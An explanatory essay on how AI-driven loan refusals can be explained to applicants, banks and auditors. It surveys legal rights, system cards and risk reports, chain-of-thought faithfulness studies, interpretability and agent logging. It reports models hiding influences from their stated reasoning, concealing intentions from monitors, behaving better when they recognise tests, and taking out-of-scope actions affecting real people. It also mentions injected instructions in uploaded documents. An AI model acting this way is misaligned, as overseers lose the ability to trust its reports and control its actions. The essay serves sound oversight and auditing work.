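This is roughly what the applicant could ask for in December 2026. They could not, in any of these places, insist on seeing the model's code or the validation team's file.

| Place | What they could demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under the GDPR, a copy of their data. For a fully automated decision, also an account of which data counted and how, and a human review. For most consumer loans, an explanation and a review even if automation played only a part. | The consumer loan rights depend on national laws. Article 86 may not help until December 2027, or at all if the model is older. |
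| United States | The specific main reasons for the refusal. If a credit report played a part, the score, a free copy of the report and the correction of any errors. | The lender need not explain how a factor counted or what would have led to approval. |
| Canada | Access to their personal information and the correction of any errors. In Quebec, also the reasons and main factors behind a fully automated decision, and a chance to put their case to an employee. | OSFI's guideline gives customers no rights, and federally regulated banks may dispute that Quebec's law applies to them. |
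| United Kingdom | A copy of their data and the name of any credit reference agency whose information led to the refusal. For a fully automated decision, also meaningful information about its logic, and a human review. | The rights to an explanation and a review fall away if a loan officer was meaningfully involved. |

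## Do these layers work for language models and AI agents?

The loan model does one job, so the bank knows who receives its decisions and how a mistake would affect them. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use the same model to write birthday poems, summarise medical files and screen job applicants. For most of these uses, the developer doesn't know the reader or the stakes, so it can't match an explanation to them.

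The outputs are also harder to explain. SHAP divides a score among a model's inputs, but a language model produces pages of text and can take actions if someone connects it to other software. It can then write fluent reasons for what it did, but these may not be the actual reasons.

Suppose the bank builds a loan agent on a language model that it rents from a developer. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps and chooses which tools to use. This one reads the applicant's bank statements, orders a credit report, runs the bank's default model and writes a memo recommending refusal. The loan officer reads the memo and signs it. The same four people then ask for an explanation of the refusal.

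### Documents about every use and none in particular

Developers of the largest models publish system cards, which grew out of the one-to-two-page model card and can run well over 100 pages. A card in late 2026 typically describes the training data in general terms and reports scores on tests of coding, reasoning and other abilities. It covers how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists instructions an attacker hid in a document. It also reports whether the model deceived people or overstepped its permissions in tests, and whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers.

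Some developers also publish risk reports, which present an argument instead of a list of results. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It makes eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can attack one claim in such an argument and see what depends on it, which is difficult with a table of scores. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, and that the report covers a model Anthropic has no plans to release.

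Researchers, governments and rival developers can use these documents, but the bank's validation team would get much less from them. The team could learn that the model resists hidden instructions fairly well, which matters if an applicant uploads a bank statement doctored to include them, but not how often the model misreads a payslip or whether its memos are harsher on people who write poor English. The original model card was supposed to break results down by group, but a developer whose model has countless uses has no single list of the groups that matter.

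The bank therefore has to write the missing card. It can run the loan agent on past applications with known outcomes, count the errors for each group, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

Developers also disclose less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was just over 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Changes in the indicators and in the companies covered may explain some of the fall.

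Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Information about use and effects helps readers judge the stakes. A developer can't foresee every use, but it can study how people use its model after release, and a bank would want to know whether other lenders have had problems with the model. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with a bad model could still score 95.

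### Reasons the model writes itself

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so the steps can be part of how it reaches the answer. This is an advantage over SHAP values, which an analyst calculates afterwards. But the model also does a lot of computation to produce each piece, and none of that computation has to appear in the text.

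The loan officer may never see the chain of thought, because some developers display only a summary of it. If the officer later asks the agent why it recommended refusal, the agent writes a new explanation that fits the memo. This explanation is the weakest evidence of all, because the model has no general access to its earlier computation. The model is in much the same position as the clerk who guessed at the judge's reasons for refusing parole.

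Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting an influence and seeing whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

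$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{swayed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all swayed answers}}$$

The bank could do the same. Suppose it takes 1,000 applications that the agent would approve and adds a note to each saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The agent now refuses 200 of them and mentions the note in its chain of thought for 50 of those, so faithfulness is 25%. In the other 150 cases, the officer would read plausible reasons for a refusal that the note had caused. The bank should also run the unaltered applications twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and some of the 200 decisions might have changed without the note.

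Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that swayed it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so a long, careful explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

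In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from about 40% to 90%. A keyword count found the hint acknowledged in roughly 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. An officer who reads only the memo would miss most of these acknowledgements.

The two studies tested different models, and the score depends on who decides what counts as a mention, so the results don't show that models became two or three times as honest within a year. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same reasoning in three ways and got overall rates between 70% and 83%.

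Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a test without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued for each. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%. Yet in the hint test, the same Claude model did not mention three quarters of the hints it used. The results are compatible because a model can answer comparison questions consistently and still omit a hint that changed its answer. A validation team could ask the loan agent which of two applicants is riskier, then ask again with the names swapped.

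Whether a chain of thought reveals an influence also depends on how much reasoning the influence requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models nearly always revealed a hint when they needed several steps of reasoning to use it. A chain of thought is therefore decent evidence about a long calculation, because the model has to write out the steps. But an applicant who suspects discrimination is asking whether something like a surname or an age affected the decision. A chain of thought is poor evidence about that, because such an influence requires no working out.

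Training can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards a model based on how a grader rates its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report discloses that the company exposed chains of thought to this pressure "quite a lot". Researchers have also found that some recent models can keep their intentions out of text they expect a monitor to read.

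The bank can get a better answer by changing the surname or age on many applications and comparing the recommendations. This measures their influence directly, without relying on the agent's own explanation.

### Measuring which words mattered

Feature attribution works by the same principle, but LIME needs a score to track, and a memo has none. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, solves this by measuring how far the whole range of likely outputs shifts. The method otherwise follows LIME, using copies of the prompt with some words changed or missing:

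$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{j} w_j \,\bigl(h_\theta(z_j) - \Delta(x, \hat{x}_j)\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt and $\hat{x}_j$ is an altered copy. $\Delta$ measures how much the output's meaning changes, $z_j$ records which words the copy contains, and $w_j$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted sum $h_\theta$ has one number for each word, and a heatmap shows these numbers as darker or lighter shading.

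One of the prompts Dehghani tested was "What is the meaning of life?" It has six words, so there are only 64 ways to keep or drop them, and 60 altered copies could cover nearly all of them. For a loan file with 30 sentences, there are more than a billion ways to keep or drop sentences. The bank would do better to treat each document as one unit and remove the payslip, the employer's letter or the manager's note in turn. The result would show that the manager's note changed the memo, but not how the model used it.

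To find that out, someone has to look inside the network. Interpretability researchers search for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and watch what changes. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains an example. In safety tests the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and the scores could not show whether its good behaviour depended on recognising this. Anthropic's researchers found patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran tests again. Misbehaviour increased in some cases.

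So the original scores made the model look somewhat better than it was, and readers of the card know this only because the developer checked and published the result. The method is uncertain because a pattern may represent more than the label researchers give it, and suppressing it could disrupt the model in other ways. It also requires access to the network's internal activity. The bank rents its model, so it can change prompts but can't examine that activity.

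### One risk report, two versions

Developers share more with some readers than with others, and Anthropic's August risk report offers a rare chance to compare what two groups of readers could conclude. The public got a redacted version, while Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR and published their findings in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

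Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

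A member of the public could therefore have correctly concluded that the risk was low while being too confident in monitoring as a reason for it. The public layer gave too favourable an impression of monitoring, and safety will depend more on it as models become more capable and their limited ability no longer keeps the risk low. The public layer was adequate for judging whether the risk is low today, but misleading for anyone who wanted to know how long that would last.

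Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they compared two accounts by the same company and did not inspect the monitoring itself. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Redaction doesn't always mislead readers. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted any redactions by the companies that were important to its conclusions.

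These reports have weaknesses besides withheld evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that came out after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

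By November METR had much wider access, and the gap between what it and public readers could see had grown. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The changes were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

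Under the terms of that work, METR could not publish the redacted evidence, but it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers then know where the public account is incomplete, even though they can't see what is missing. A bank could similarly let an outside reviewer tell a refused applicant whether anything in the withheld file contradicts the letter. The applicant would still have to trust the reviewer, but that is easier than trusting the bank.

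### Explaining a chain of actions

An agent can make a mistake long before it writes its memo. Suppose the loan agent takes 60 steps, and at the seventh it records an income of £2,500 a month as £2,500 a year. It passes this figure to the default model, which returns a high risk. SHAP correctly attributes the score to low income. The agent weighs the score sensibly in its chain of thought, then writes a memo recommending refusal because the applicant earns too little. Each explanation is faithful to its own step, but the refusal is still a mistake, and only a record of the steps shows where the error occurred.

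Robotics researchers had a design for such records before language models became common as agents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. All its sensor readings, beliefs and decisions pass through one central component, which stores them. If the operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the rover can reply that its sensors detected an obstacle and that its rules forbid collisions, perhaps with a photograph of the obstacle. A safety inspector can also ask why it can't go to waypoint X. The rover then tests the instruction without moving and reports which rule blocks it.

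The rover can give both readers faithful explanations because it chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. (The paper presents a design and a worked example, but leaves building the system to future work.) A language model has no such plans, but the bank can still store what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned. This part of the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. The reasons recorded between the steps are chains of thought, so they are open to the same doubts as any other chain of thought.

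The inspector's dry run doesn't transfer so well either, since an agent may behave differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a government test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. If every run carried that risk independently, someone who replayed the test five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

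$$\left(\tfrac{34}{43}\right)^5 \approx 0.31$$

The bank's auditor should therefore ask how often the agent does something, and not settle for one clean demonstration.

Someone also has to read the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material to share with METR. The company then ran a filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it picked out. This search found no other cases as serious.

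Reading 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so there was little alternative to using AI. But a Claude model was checking records of Claude models, and it might miss the same problems they do. A bank could have a different developer's model summarise its agent's logs, and staff could read a random sample in full to measure what the summaries leave out. The fourth incident also suggests that preparing records for an outsider is worthwhile in itself.

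Logs can also fail to reach the people who need them. Constantin describes a setting, meant for Anthropic's internal use, that stopped filters from blocking help with biological weapons. For 11 months it applied to around 133 million exchanges with contractors who rated or tested the models. It also switched off the logging that would have alerted reviewers to this traffic. Anthropic could investigate later only because the raw transcripts still existed. The public knows about this because Anthropic put it in the risk report, which counts in favour of such reports. This is a reason for the bank to store the raw record separately from any alerts or summaries it produces.

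### What the operator, the developer and the auditor each understand

Nobody in the loan case understands the whole agent. The language model's developer can study the network but hasn't seen the applicant's file, while the bank has the file and the log but can't examine the network's internals. The loan officer has only a memo and ten minutes to consider it.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) accepts this as permanent and asks what would make it tolerable. People have always relied on colleagues whose minds they can't inspect, but colleagues can be questioned and punished, work at a pace reviewers can follow, and often admit to being unsure. When an agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation assigns responsibility. Anyone who can plant text in a document the agent reads may be able to steer it, and the agent writes with nearly the same confidence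 whether or not it has good grounds.

Dykstra sets six conditions for partial understanding to count as accountable. The organisation has to state the scope and assumptions of what it understands, keep evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible and list what remains unknown. People must be able to act on the information, and someone must keep it up to date. Different roles then get different views of the same evidence. For the loan agent, the views might look like this:

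| Reader | What they must be able to do | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (operator) | Stop or correct this recommendation | The memo, with each figure linked to the page it came from, and a list of what the agent could not confirm |
| Bank's engineers (developer) | Find and repair the faulty step | The full log, with the versions of the model and tools |
| Auditor | Check that the agent stayed within its authority | The agent's permissions, its test results, the name of the person responsible, and raw logs chosen by the auditor |

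With the first of these, the officer could click "£2,500 a year" and see a monthly payslip. This takes seconds and needs no knowledge of AI, unlike judging whether the memo's reasoning is faithful.

The scheme is still an argument supported by examples. Dykstra lists measurement as an open problem, but he proposes two things to measure. Evidence linkage is whether claims lead back to evidence that someone can inspect, as the officer's figure does. Invalidation latency is how long a claim stays in use after one of its assumptions has failed. If the developer updates the language model on a Monday, the bank's test results no longer describe the system it is using. If the bank handles 300 applications each working day and notices the update a week later, it will have sent out 1,500 decisions based on those results.
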